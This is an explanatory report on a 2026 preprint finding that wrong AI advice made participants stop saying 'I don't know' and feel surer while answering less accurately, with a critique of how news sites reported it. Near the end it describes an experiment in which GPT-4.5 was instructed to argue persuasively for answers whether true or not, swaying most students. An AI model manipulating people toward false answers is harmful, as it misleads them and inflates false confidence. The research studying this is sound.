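# How the July 2026 study on AI advice and false confidence was reported

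## What the study did and found

In July 2026 Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro released *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a study of how people answer hard questions with access to an AI assistant. Marcoccia is at the École Normale Supérieure in France, Quattrociocchi at Sapienza University of Rome and Capraro at the University of Milano-Bicocca. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants. People who could consult an AI attempted nearly every question, more than people working alone did, but got far fewer right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, they also felt much surer of themselves. The AI's advice was usually wrong because the researchers had picked questions it was likely to get wrong.

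The study is a preprint, a paper released before a journal has reviewed it. In a Hungarian report of 22 July, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, PCWPlus said the study had yet to be peer reviewed. The researchers have posted their data, code and instructions to participants online, so others can rerun the analysis.

The main measure is what the authors call judgment suspension, which means declining to answer by saying "I don't know", leaving the box blank or typing something that isn't an answer. A hedged guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. Two authors sorted the responses by hand and agreed on nearly all of them. They had planned to check their sorting with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the idea because both were unreliable.

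### The questions and the advice

The researchers wanted to separate the use of AI from its accuracy, so they looked for questions that people would find hard and that the AI would answer wrongly. Anyone who gave up "I don't know" for the AI's suggestion would then usually be adopting a wrong answer. If the AI had been accurate, a drop in judgment suspension (saying "I don't know") would have shown only that people were making sensible use of a good tool.

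Marcoccia and her colleagues chose small visual details in films as the subject because language models readily make things up about them. They used Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, because it was easy to build into Qualtrics, their survey software. Participants never saw the model's name. According to StepFun's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 11 billion at a time, which makes it fast. Its strengths are mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. The base version scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. StepFun presents this as a good result for a model of its size, but it still means missing about two questions in three.

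Every participant in all five experiments got the same six questions. In four of the experiments, the researchers used recorded advice, which consisted of three replies per question that Step 3.5 Flash had produced during the first experiment.

| Question | Answers the researchers accepted | The three recorded replies |
|---|---|---|
| Animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* | sea monster, monster, griffin, dragon, bird | boar; crocodile; wolf |
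| Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* | crown, milkmaid, German, Heidi or halo braid; a braid around her head | finger waves; two braids coiled into buns; loose waves |
| Colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* | white and red, white, red | blue; yellow with black trim; white with dark blue trim |
| Vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* | 2008 blue Toyota Aygo, a Toyota, a blue car, an old car, a car | Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo Giulia; Fiat 600 |
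| Colour of the turtle in *Momo* | green, brown, blue | grey; yellow with black patterns; green |
| Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* | a cat | monkey; falcon; dove |

The wrong replies included specific details. In one, Monica Bellucci plays Monica and drives an Alfa Romeo, but the actress in the film is Paola Cortellesi. In another, Asenath's dove appears throughout the story as a symbol of peace and hope. But one of the eighteen replies, the green turtle, was correct under the researchers' own answer key, and the white uniform with blue trim was half correct.

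The answer key is lenient. A participant who had never heard of *Like a Cat on a Highway* could write "a car" and get the point. The key also accepts red or white for the football kit and any of three common colours for the turtle. This matters for the comparison between groups, since people tend to guess vaguely when they have nothing to go on and to give a specific wrong answer after reading one. Someone who had just seen "Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio" on the screen was unlikely to type "a car". So the scoring probably widened the gap in accuracy somewhat, and some of the baseline group's correct answers will have been lucky guesses. The lenient scoring doesn't affect judgment suspension, where any guess counts as an answer.

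A supplement also includes replies from three better-known models, collected on 9 July 2026, as examples of leading systems that hallucinate on the same questions. The replies are more accurate than that description suggests. By the researchers' key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered five of the six questions acceptably, missing only Monica's vehicle (GPT-5.5 said it was a scooter). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about the hairstyle, the uniform and the cat. It named the wrong model of Toyota, which the key would still accept as "a Toyota", called the turtle purple, and declined to name a single animal for the pirate ship because the figurehead changes from album to album. These are single replies, so they are weak evidence of how often each model would be right. They do show that Step 3.5 Flash did much worse on these questions than the assistants most people were using that summer.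 The experiments' results still stand, because they only required wrong advice, whatever its source. But the error rate describes one model's recorded answers and is not an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong about films.

### Five experiments

Study 1a was the simplest version. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, offered each of them 30 pence and analysed 314 complete responses. They randomly assigned participants to an AI group or a baseline group with no AI. Participants in the AI group could choose to send each question to the model, and those who did saw a short live reply before typing an answer. Everyone in both groups could decline any question. The baseline group declined 36% of the time and the AI group 6%.

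Live queries sometimes failed or were answered late when the model was busy. Study 1b, with 310 participants in the United States, repeated the experiment with the recorded replies. A participant who asked for advice got one of the three replies for that question, drawn at random. Judgment suspension was 44% in the baseline group and 3% in the AI group, the largest gap between the two in the study. Study 1b is the only one of the five experiments that the team did not preregister, meaning that they did not publicly file their hypothesis and analysis plan in advance. They regarded it as a near copy of Study 1a, which they had preregistered.

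An obvious objection to both experiments is that participants' answers didn't affect their pay. Someone earning 30 pence for a survey has little reason to be careful, and pasting in whatever the AI suggests is the quickest way to finish. In Study 2 (812 participants), half of the people in each group therefore earned 10 cents for every right answer, lost 10 cents for every wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The other half answered without these stakes, as before. In that half, the baseline group declined 17% of questions and the AI group 1%.

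Study 2 was also the only experiment that asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without stakes, the average rating was 29.6 in the baseline group and 75.9 in the AI group. The baseline group's confidence was close to its accuracy, as it answered 27.6% of the questions correctly, while the AI group answered 10% correctly. Participants also rated the questions they declined, which must have lowered the baseline average, but not by enough to matter. Even if every declined question had been rated zero, the baseline average for answered questions would have been about 36.

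This rise is described as nearly a doubling in the paper's abstract and as roughly two and a half times in its discussion. The larger figure is for participants with no money at risk. The smaller one fits those who had money at risk, whose average was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

Study 3 (843 participants) kept the stakes, dropped the confidence ratings and put a reminder of the payment rule next to every question. Without stakes, judgment suspension was 32% in the baseline group and 2% in the AI group. In the earlier studies, people had chosen whether to ask the AI for advice. In Study 4 (853 participants), the AI's reply appeared beside each question automatically, much as a search engine places an AI summary above its results. The baseline group suspended judgment 35% of the time and the AI group 1%, so it made almost no difference whether people asked for the advice or were shown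 it automatically.

The effect is in the same direction in all five studies, and with samples this large, chance is very unlikely to explain it. The baseline rates vary from 17% to 44%, although the six questions were the same each time. The lowest rate comes from Study 2, possibly because of its confidence scale. A person who can write "green" and then rate the answer 5 out of 100 has less need to write "I don't know". If so, measuring confidence also changed the behaviour being studied, and the effect on judgment suspension in Study 2 (16 percentage points, against 29 to 41 in the other four) is an underestimate. The paper does not test this explanation.

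In Studies 2 to 4 combined, again without stakes, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly when they had no AI and 9.2% when they had it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presented this pooled accuracy, the fall from 44% to 3% in Study 1b and the ratings from Study 2 as a single result, though the three came from different sets of people.

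### One hundred questions

These are percentages of different things, so they are easier to understand through one experiment. Suppose each group in Study 3 without stakes faces 100 questions.

For every 100 questions, the baseline group declined to answer 32, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. The AI group declined 2, got 11 right and got 87 wrong.

The AI group attempted 30 more questions than the baseline group but gave 17 fewer correct answers and 47 more wrong ones. About four in ten of the baseline group's answers were correct, compared with about one in nine of the AI group's.

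The drop in correct answers from 28 to 11 is more damaging than the disappearance of "I don't know". Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the AI group would presumably have scored about 28 without the advice. If people had turned to the AI only where they would otherwise have declined to answer, they would have kept those correct answers and added some wrong ones. The advice therefore turned some would-be-correct answers into errors, as the researchers point out. They describe these as answers people knew or could have reached, though some were probably guesses, given the lenient key.

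The recorded replies allow a rough check of how closely people followed the advice. A participant who copied every reply would be right between 6% and 11% of the time, depending on whether the coders gave credit for the white uniform with blue trim. The AI groups without stakes did about the same, answering correctly 10%, 11% and 7% of the time in Studies 2, 3 and 4. In Study 2, these participants asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions.

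### What money changed

Under the payment rule in the stakes conditions, the best strategy is to decline to answer when less than 50% sure. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is above one half. The researchers expected stakes to make people more willing to say "I don't know", and they expected the ready answers of an available AI to weaken this effect. This interaction, in which the effect of money depends on whether an AI is available, was the main preregistered prediction of Studies 2, 3 and 4.

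| Study | Group | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Baseline | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | AI | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | Baseline | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | AI | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | Baseline | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | AI | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

The predicted interaction did not appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, higher stakes raised judgment suspension by 9 percentage points in the baseline group and by 6 in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Study 4, the rise was slightly larger with the AI than without it. The samples were big enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small interaction, so its absence is fairly informative. A secondary prediction, that higher stakes would increase judgment suspension among people without AI, clearly held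 only in Study 3.

The percentage-point comparison doesn't show how close to zero the AI groups started. Their rise from 2% to 8% is a fourfold increase, while the rise from 32% to 41% in the groups without AI is an increase of just over a quarter. In relative terms, money did more for the people with AI, which is the opposite of what the authors had predicted. Neither comparison supports the original hypothesis.

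Money had a more consistent effect on accuracy. In all three experiments people with the AI got more questions right when they were paid for it, and their scores of 14% to 17% are higher than copying alone could produce. Some of them must have overruled the advice and been right to. In Study 2 they also asked for it a little less, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4. Among people without AI, stakes improved accuracy in Study 2 and did nothing in Studies 3 and 4. (One sentence in the results section of the preprint has this backwards, attributing the improvement to the people without AI. The figures beside it are clear.)

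Still, the AI groups always fell far short of the baseline groups. When money was at stake in Study 3, the baseline group declined to answer 41% of the questions, got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents per person over the six questions. The AI group declined 8%, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents per person. Someone who typed "I don't know" six times would have done better than the average member of either group.

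### How the authors explain it

Marcoccia and her colleagues suggest that people answer a question only when their sense of knowing enough reaches a threshold, and that seeing a fluent answer on the screen lowers that threshold. This would explain why participants said "I don't know" less often and were more confident. Because the advice was bad, it would also explain their errors.

The researchers find the degree of deference surprising because older research shows that people usually give advice too little weight. They move only about a third of the way towards it when moving halfway would serve them better. Advice that conflicts with people's hunches also normally makes them less sure, but here it seems to have made them surer, as though they had settled on the AI's answer before properly considering their own.

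The authors conclude from the effect of money that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity", since people could still exercise their own judgment when they had a reason to. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Money recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and 10 cents an answer may have been too little to show what people were capable of. The authors also acknowledge that they did not record whether participants looked the answers up elsewhere. Someone who rejected the AI's monkey and found the cat with a web search was more willing to make an effort, but was not relying on their own knowledge of the film.

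The study also connects its results to "epistemia", a concept two of its authors had introduced earlier. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defines it as "the structural condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". In plainer words, the fact that an answer sounds right takes the place of checking whether it is. The 2025 paper's argument starts from how a language model writes. At each step, the model computes how likely every possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, and picks one. Nothing in this procedure compares the sentence with the world, so the same process produces both true and false continuations. A person who is unsure can withhold judgment, but on this account a model has to produce something, and when it writes "I'm not sure", that is just more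 text, not a sign of inner doubt. The July study takes the argument one step further and suggests that when people hand a question to a system that cannot suspend judgment, they may become unable to suspend it themselves.

The experiments do not test epistemia directly, and the concept has changed since the 2025 paper. There, epistemia is a property of the situation that generative AI creates. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expressly deny that it is a psychological quirk or another name for automation bias (accepting a machine's recommendation with too little checking). They hold that it persists even when the system is accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. In the July study, epistemia is a tendency of people to accept AI output because it sounds plausible, and all the evidence for it comes from a case where the output was mostly false.

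The design also leaves the cause open because all the advice was fluent and came from an AI. No group saw the same wrong answers in clumsy prose, from a stranger, or in a list of search results. The paper lists three possible explanations that still need to be separated: people may trust the AI, having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to something, or fluent text may suppress the signal that would otherwise make people pause.

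*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply from within philosophy, accepts that the danger of epistemia is real but disputes the comparison between human and machine on which the concept rests. It argues that a language model reproduces the outward form of finished reasoning, including definitions, qualifications and counterarguments, and not just a conclusion. The missing part is the human interpretation and verification that could give such text any authority. On that view, the behavior to watch is whether people check the text, which the five experiments did not record.

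### The limits the authors state

All the evidence comes from one kind of question, about films. The authors expect the effect to extend to other subjects, because their proposed mechanism depends on a fluent answer being available, whatever its subject, and because the effect held for both famous and obscure films. They have not yet tested this. Most people also have no stake in being right about a detail like a forgotten turtle, so the authors would like to see experiments in which mistakes have consequences beyond the loss of 10 cents. They do not know whether larger sums, or a risk to someone's reputation, would close more of the gap. They also propose testing whether teaching people when language models fail would protect them from "cognitive surrender", the term Shaw and Nave coined in 2026 for adopting an AI's answer instead of reasoning for oneself.

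The researchers designed the AI to be almost always wrong and did not tell participants this. They treat this as the most open of the study's limits. Nobody has used this method to show whether people still answer "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. Those answers might disappear just as completely, but much of that change would then be reasonable.

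## The first reports: The Register, The Next Web and TechRadar

The first reports of the study appeared on 19 July 2026, at most ten days after the paper became public, since its supplement includes chatbot replies from 9 July. The Next Web, a technology news site, ran an article by Ana Maria Constantin that day. TechRadar's shorter piece, *'For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important'*, ends with the credit "Via The Register", so The Register, a British technology site, had covered the study before TechRadar.

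### Where the quotations came from

Constantin quoted Capraro, the paper's contact author, summing up the result: "the accuracy was only one third, but they were twice as confident". She also quoted him on why it matters that humans can say "I don't know", which he described as recognising the limits of our own knowledge. Neither remark is in the paper. TechRadar put the second in its headline and credited The Register, so The Register is a likely source for it, but The Next Web credits no other outlet. Constantin may have spoken to Capraro herself, or he may have given several reporters the same statement.

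New Scientist does not seem to have covered the study, although one news digest could give the impression that it did. Feedbagel's *Science roundup* (2026) for 19 July led with the finding that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, and placed a New Scientist article by David Robson under the same heading. Robson's article is about how much AI to use in creative work.

The figures also appeared the same day in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), classifies the study as a case of direct harm. This is an odd label for an experiment in which researchers arranged the errors on purpose and the harm was limited to wrong answers about films. An AI generated the entry's summary, and the monitor carries a warning not to treat its entries as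 the OECD's official views. The entry and The Next Web give the same percentages for "I don't know" and for accuracy, including 27% for a number that the paper prints as 27.5%. None of these percentages is in the paper's abstract, so the two probably share a source or one drew on the other.

### One article, several experiments

Constantin correctly named all three authors and their universities, and explained that they used a model they expected to be wrong so that participants' trust in it could not be called sensible. She did not mention that the paper is a preprint, or that it reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Omitting the number of experiments matters most, because it makes her figures look like the results of a single experiment.

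| Figures in The Next Web | Where they come from | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 44% to 3% | Study 1b | Average share of questions declined |
| 27% to 9% | Studies 2, 3 and 4 combined, no stakes | Share of all questions answered correctly |
| 30% to 76% | Study 2, no stakes | Average confidence rating, from 0 to 100 |
| 3% to 8% | 3% from Study 1b, 8% from Study 3 with stakes | Average share of questions declined with AI |
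| 9% to 16% | 9% from Studies 2 to 4 combined, 16% from Study 3 with stakes | Share of all questions answered correctly with AI |

Study 1b had the highest baseline of the five experiments. In the three experiments behind the accuracy figures, people without AI declined about 28% of questions on average when no money was at stake, and people with AI declined about 1%. The paper gives no accuracy or confidence figures for Study 1b.

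No group in the study matches the one a reader will picture after combining the figures. That imagined group, without AI, declined 44 of every 100 questions, got 27 right and got 29 wrong, so it was right almost half the time when it answered. Study 2 is the only experiment that measured declining, accuracy and confidence in the same people, and its results without stakes look different.

| For every 100 questions | Declined | Right | Wrong |
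|---|---|---|---|
| Combined press figures, no AI | 44 | 27 | 29 |
| Combined press figures, with AI | 3 | 9 | 88 |
| Study 2, no AI | 17 | 28 | 55 |
| Study 2, with AI | 1 | 10 | 89 |

On the combined figures, AI advice adds 59 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 34 in Study 2. The difference comes entirely from the people without AI, who look much more careful in the press figures than they were. In Study 2 they mostly guessed, and were right on only a third of the questions they attempted. They knew they were guessing, but showed it more often by giving low confidence ratings than by declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues dropped the ratings from Study 3, partly because they suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing, so there are no confidence ratings from a group that said "I don't know" anywhere near 44% of the time.

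The study compared different people, each of whom answered the six questions once, so it does not show anyone losing a habit. Verbs such as "collapsed", "dropped" and "rose" can also mislead readers into thinking that it followed the same people before and after they started using AI.

The overall story still holds, because in Study 2 alone, declined answers almost disappeared, correct answers fell by nearly two thirds and confidence rose steeply. Constantin could have written nearly the same article from that study, using 17% to 1% in place of 44% to 3%.

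### "Three times less accurate"

Capraro's "one third" became "three times less accurate" in The Next Web's headline. That ratio is right for the combined results when no money was at stake, where people got 27.5% right without AI and 9.2% with it. The ratio was about 2.6 in Study 3 and nearly 4 in Study 4. When money was at stake, people got about 29% right without AI and about 16% with it across the three experiments, which is less than a twofold difference.

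These percentages count declined questions as not answered correctly. The gap is wider when only attempted questions are counted. Without stakes, people working alone correctly answered about 38% of the questions they attempted, compared with about 9% for people with AI.

A more serious problem is that the ratio depends on which model the researchers picked, since participants with AI scored about as well as if they had copied its replies. Anyone who copied the supplement's sample replies from GPT-5.5 would have got five of the six questions right, or 83%, three times the score of people working alone. With that model, the same experiment might have produced a headline about AI making people three times *more* accurate. The 83% is only a rough guide, but it shows that "three times less accurate" can't be a general estimate of how AI affects the accuracy of people's answers.

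Constantin told readers that Step 3.5 Flash was usually wrong on these questions. But she also wrote that the researchers chose questions on which AI models typically fail. That is too broad, because GPT-5.5 and the other leading models in the supplement did well.

### "Twice as confident"

This phrase is also Capraro's, and it understates the figures printed beneath it. The paper describes the rise as "nearly doubled", which fits the participants with money at stake, and as "two and a half times", which fits those without. The Next Web printed "nearly doubled" above the figures for participants without money at stake.

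The ratings are average positions on a scale, so writing them as percentages can mislead too. Readers could take "Confidence rose from 30% to 76%" to mean that three quarters of participants felt confident. The 76 and the article's 9% for accuracy come from different sets of experiments, but comparing them does little harm because accuracy in Study 2, which produced the 76, was 10%.

### "Monetary incentives barely helped"

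The Next Web's subheading is harsher than the article itself, where Constantin wrote that incentives helped, "but not much". How much they helped depends on the measure. Averaged over Studies 2, 3 and 4, stakes raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from about 1% to just under 6%, compared with 28% for people with neither AI nor stakes. That closed about a sixth of the gap, so "barely" is fair. Accuracy rose from 9% to 16%, compared with 27.5% for people with neither. That closed more than a third of the gap, which is hard to dismiss, even though most of the gap remained.

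The article's version of the first comparison, from 3% to 8%, combines figures from two different experiments. In Study 3, where the 8% comes from, the AI group without stakes declined 2% of the time, so the real increase was larger than the one Constantin reported. But 8% is also the best result of the three experiments. In Study 2, where participants read the payment rule only once at the start, stakes made no detectable difference to how often people with AI declined.

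People consulted the AI less often when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 out of six questions when they stood to gain or lose money, and on 5.3 when they didn't. Money had no clear effect on how sure they felt. In Study 2, people with AI were about as confident on average with stakes as without. This is probably the best evidence for The Next Web's pessimism, but the article doesn't mention it.

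The payments were small, but less trivial than "10 cents" sounds. Six correct answers would have earned a participant 60 cents, more than the 30 pence they received for taking part, though most people could not expect to score nearly that well.

### Availability and use

Earlier work on cognitive surrender had recorded whether people followed wrong advice. Constantin recognised that this study was new because it also recorded whether they stopped saying "I don't know". She followed the paper in attributing the change to "the mere availability of AI"; its abstract makes the same claim about merely having access.

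The experiments don't quite show that. In Studies 2 and 3, people who had access to the advice and no stakes used it on more than five questions out of six, and in Study 4 everyone saw it whether they wanted to or not. Nearly all of the people with access were therefore looking at a specific answer when they decided whether to commit to one. Someone who has a chatbot open but never asks it anything might say "I don't know" as often as before. Testing this would require separate results for the questions on which people chose not to ask, which the paper does not report.

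### Children and Google's search summaries

The last part of The Next Web's article is about children. According to Constantin, Capraro is especially worried about them because they are growing up with these systems before they have learned to think critically. The worry is reasonable, but the study provides no evidence on it because the participants came from Prolific, which accepts only adults.

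Constantin linked this concern to Google, writing that the company had replaced links with confident AI summaries and that Common Sense Media had that week called the design an "unacceptable risk" for students. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology and media for families, published that rating on 15 July. It applies to children and teenagers generally, and covers Google Search's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary at the top of the results, and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. Users can still reach the links by scrolling past a summary, but they cannot turn the summaries off.

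Overconfident answers were only part of the reason for the rating. *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media's full assessment, reports that researchers ran more than 2,600 tests between 19 May and 1 July, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. The most serious failures involved children in danger. The researchers judged that 214 of the prompts they gave each feature called for a crisis line or a medical referral. AI Overview provided one in 58% of these cases and AI Mode in 77%, below the minimum standard of 95%. AI Mode also completed all 180 homework assignments the researchers gave it.

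The findings on reliability are closer to the subject of the July study. Google's features gave substantially different answers to more than four in ten history questions when the researchers repeated the search, and presented right and wrong answers in equally confident language. Common Sense Media's survey earlier in the year found that 75% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used or interacted with AI summaries in search results. Study 4 was designed with such summaries in mind, so Constantin had good reason to make the connection. Neither source tested whether children who read these summaries become less willing to say that they don't know.

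Google disputes the assessment, saying that the prompts did not reflect typical use and that it could not reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). Common Sense Media showed Google a draft and corrected some facts. It acknowledges that results may differ outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where it ran the tests. Common Sense Media also discloses that the institute behind the assessment takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates.

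The Next Web had covered the rating separately, in *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"*, and added to the headline that "Google cannot turn it off". Common Sense Media's complaint was that parents and schools can't turn the features off. It asked Google to switch them off by default for minors, which assumes that Google can. Constantin's article on the July study avoids this mistake, but it ends with the sweeping claim that AI products never say "I don't know". Common Sense Media's assessment found that Google's features sometimes withhold an answer and show only links.

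### What TechRadar stressed

TechRadar presented the study as a warning about critical thinking, under a headline suggesting that AI "really might be harming our critical thinking skills". The article opens with the idea that humans are struggling to compete with AI at such thinking. The experiments asked people to recall small details from films in a single sitting. They did not test critical thinking as a skill or set people against AI. The article never mentions films, so readers had little chance of noticing the mismatch. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue for a loss of willingness, which they expressly distinguish from a loss of ability.

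The only results it gives are the 44% and 3% from Study 1b, which it misreads as shares of people. According to its summary, only "3% of participants" with AI were willing to say "I don't know". The 3% is the share of the six questions that participants declined, on average. Depending on how those declined answers were spread out, anywhere from 3% to about 16% of participants with AI could have said "I don't know" at least once. For people without AI, the range is 44% to 100%.

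The summary also shortens a quotation from the paper to "AI... eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment". In the original, access to AI "nearly eliminated" it, but the ellipsis replaces "nearly". Further down, TechRadar quotes the sentence with "nearly" included.

The article is also imprecise about other details. It describes the payments as an incentive to be more honest, but the researchers were paying for correct answers. It credits this paper with discovering that access to outside information makes people overconfident, which the authors attribute to earlier research on internet searches. It gives none of the accuracy or confidence figures, doesn't mention that the paper is a preprint, and doesn't name any of the authors, including the one quoted in its headline. It does make clear that the researchers deliberately used an inaccurate model, and a quotation mentions the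 five experiments, but not the number of participants.

TechRadar also went further than The Next Web in drawing a practical lesson, reporting that the researchers call for more education in AI and in checking its output. In the paper, the researchers propose this only for later studies, and they have no results showing that such teaching works.

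## Tom's Guide: a writer tests ChatGPT on herself

On 20 July 2026, a day after the first reports, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide published an article in which its AI editor, Amanda Caswell, tried a version of the experiment on herself. She uses ChatGPT all the time for research and brainstorming, and she wondered whether she had slipped into the habit the researchers described.

Caswell picked questions she suspected would be hard or easily confused: obscure film trivia, older technology, historical details and questions about images. She also invented one about greeting cards made of cockroaches. For each question, she guessed the answer from memory, asked ChatGPT, and then compared both answers with sources she trusted.

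The writer quickly noticed that a confident reply made her question her own answer, even when her guess was right. She briefly doubted a childhood memory and caught herself thinking that ChatGPT "probably knows better". She doesn't say what the memory was or whether she gave it up.

She adopted three habits after the test and recommends them to readers. She goes to original sources instead of relying on the AI's summary, confirms statistics through independent search engines, and checks quotations, dates and names against primary references. She estimates that this takes a minute or two.

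### Her account of the study

Caswell got the main idea across. She explained that the researchers deliberately used questions the AI would probably get wrong, that people with AI became far less likely to say "I don't know", and that they felt surer of their answers. But she gave no percentages and did not mention the five experiments, the number of participants, or that the paper is a preprint. She also did not name or quote any of the authors.

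The article credits the experiment to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, which had no part in it. The study's three authors work at universities in France and Italy. A copy of the article saved on 21 July, the day after publication, still has the wrong institutions and no correction.

The mix-up may come from an earlier paper, though this is only a guess. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Lee was at Carnegie Mellon and Sarkar at Microsoft Research. Fortune (2025) was among the outlets that covered the survey, calling it a Microsoft study with troubling implications for workers. The July preprint also cites it. A journalist writing quickly about AI and critical thinking could easily have attributed the newer results to the older paper's institutions.

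The two studies have little else in common. Lee and colleagues asked workers to describe occasions when they had used AI on the job, 936 in all, and to report whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. They did not give anyone wrong advice or count how often people said "I don't know". Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Because these are people's own reports, collected at one time, they can't show that AI made anyone think less.

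Caswell's other clear error is her claim that accuracy "stagnated". Without stakes, it fell by two thirds. Her version suggests that the AI made people more confident but did no harm, leaving their scores about the same. The fall means that people gave up answers they would have got right, as Caswell nearly did with her childhood memory.

She also misdescribes the design, saying that each participant could answer alone, ask the AI or say "I don't know". A baseline group, chosen at random, had no AI to ask. If participants had chosen whether to use the AI, those who consulted it might have been the ones who knew least about films, and their low scores would have been weak evidence of the advice's effect.

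Two smaller points are closer to the paper. She writes that people without AI admitted ignorance "nearly half the time", which fits only Study 1b, where the rate was highest. She also reports that the researchers see the result as a sign of automation bias. They do discuss it, but mainly to explain why people relied on the AI less when money was at stake.

### What one person's test can show

Caswell doesn't report how many questions she asked, how many she or ChatGPT got right, or how often she would have changed her answer. She also had no comparison group. She ran the test just after reading about the effect, chose the questions herself, and knew that she would check every answer, all of which probably made her more careful than usual.

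The AI was different too. Caswell used ChatGPT, without saying which version, and GPT-5.5 had done well on the researchers' film questions. Without the scores, there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT did as well on hers. If it did, doubting her memory was often sensible, even if it was a mistake in the cases she remembers.

The cockroach question instead tests whether a chatbot goes along with a false premise, since a good answer would be that the cards don't exist. Caswell doesn't say how ChatGPT replied.

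Most importantly, Caswell always guessed first, so her method left out the behaviour at the centre of the study, which was choosing between answering and saying "I don't know". Guessing first also meant she always had her own answer to compare with the AI's suggestion, while participants in the July experiments could read the suggestion before forming a view.

That difference gives her test one advantage. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record what people would have answered before they saw the advice, so they had to infer its effect from group averages. Caswell could notice the advice influencing a particular answer as it happened. Her one case shows that an experienced user who expects mistakes can feel that influence, but it doesn't show how often people give in to it.

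Psychologists have long studied advice the same way. They ask people a question, give them advice and let them answer again. Several recent experiments did this with AI, and they are better evidence of whether guessing first would protect anyone.

### Does it help to answer first?

There is good reason to think it would, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. Someone who commits to an answer before reading the AI's starts from their own, and at least has to notice if the two disagree. Designers call features that make people stop and think in this way "cognitive forcing functions". *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarizes earlier research as showing that these features reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373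 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such features failed.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. In each of its four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again. In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. The students knew the adviser might be wrong.

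The students had felt very sure about the first four questions, with an average confidence of 91%. When the AI opened by arguing against a correct answer, it still changed the student's mind 61% of the time, though this figure is rough because only about a quarter of the students faced this. They had felt unsure about the fifth question, and there the AI always argued against their first answer. It changed their minds 79% of the time. Their average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

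People who had already committed to an answer still became much more confident without becoming more accurate. Jones and colleagues had no group that saw the advice before answering, so their results don't prove that answering first is useless. In their third experiment, conversations with the AI were much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Their participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. In the experiment closest to Caswell's method, 86 people judged 40 pairs with no AI and 40 with the AI's verdict shown beside the faces. For another 40, they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

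Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct decision, participants who had decided first kept their answer 84% of the time. But sometimes they made the same mistake as the AI on their own, and then no warning appeared. Counting those cases, they ended up agreeing with a wrong verdict in 2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the verdict from the start. The AI was wrong on only three pairs in every 40, so this comparison rests on few errors. Still, it suggests that guessing first can make a shared mistake look like confirmation. Caswell's method avoids this only because she checked both answers against a third source.

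Kokje and colleagues also let people choose when to see the advice. The 80 participants in that experiment asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs. When they didn't look, they did better than usual on the pairs the AI had misjudged but worse on those it had judged correctly. Their overall accuracy didn't improve.

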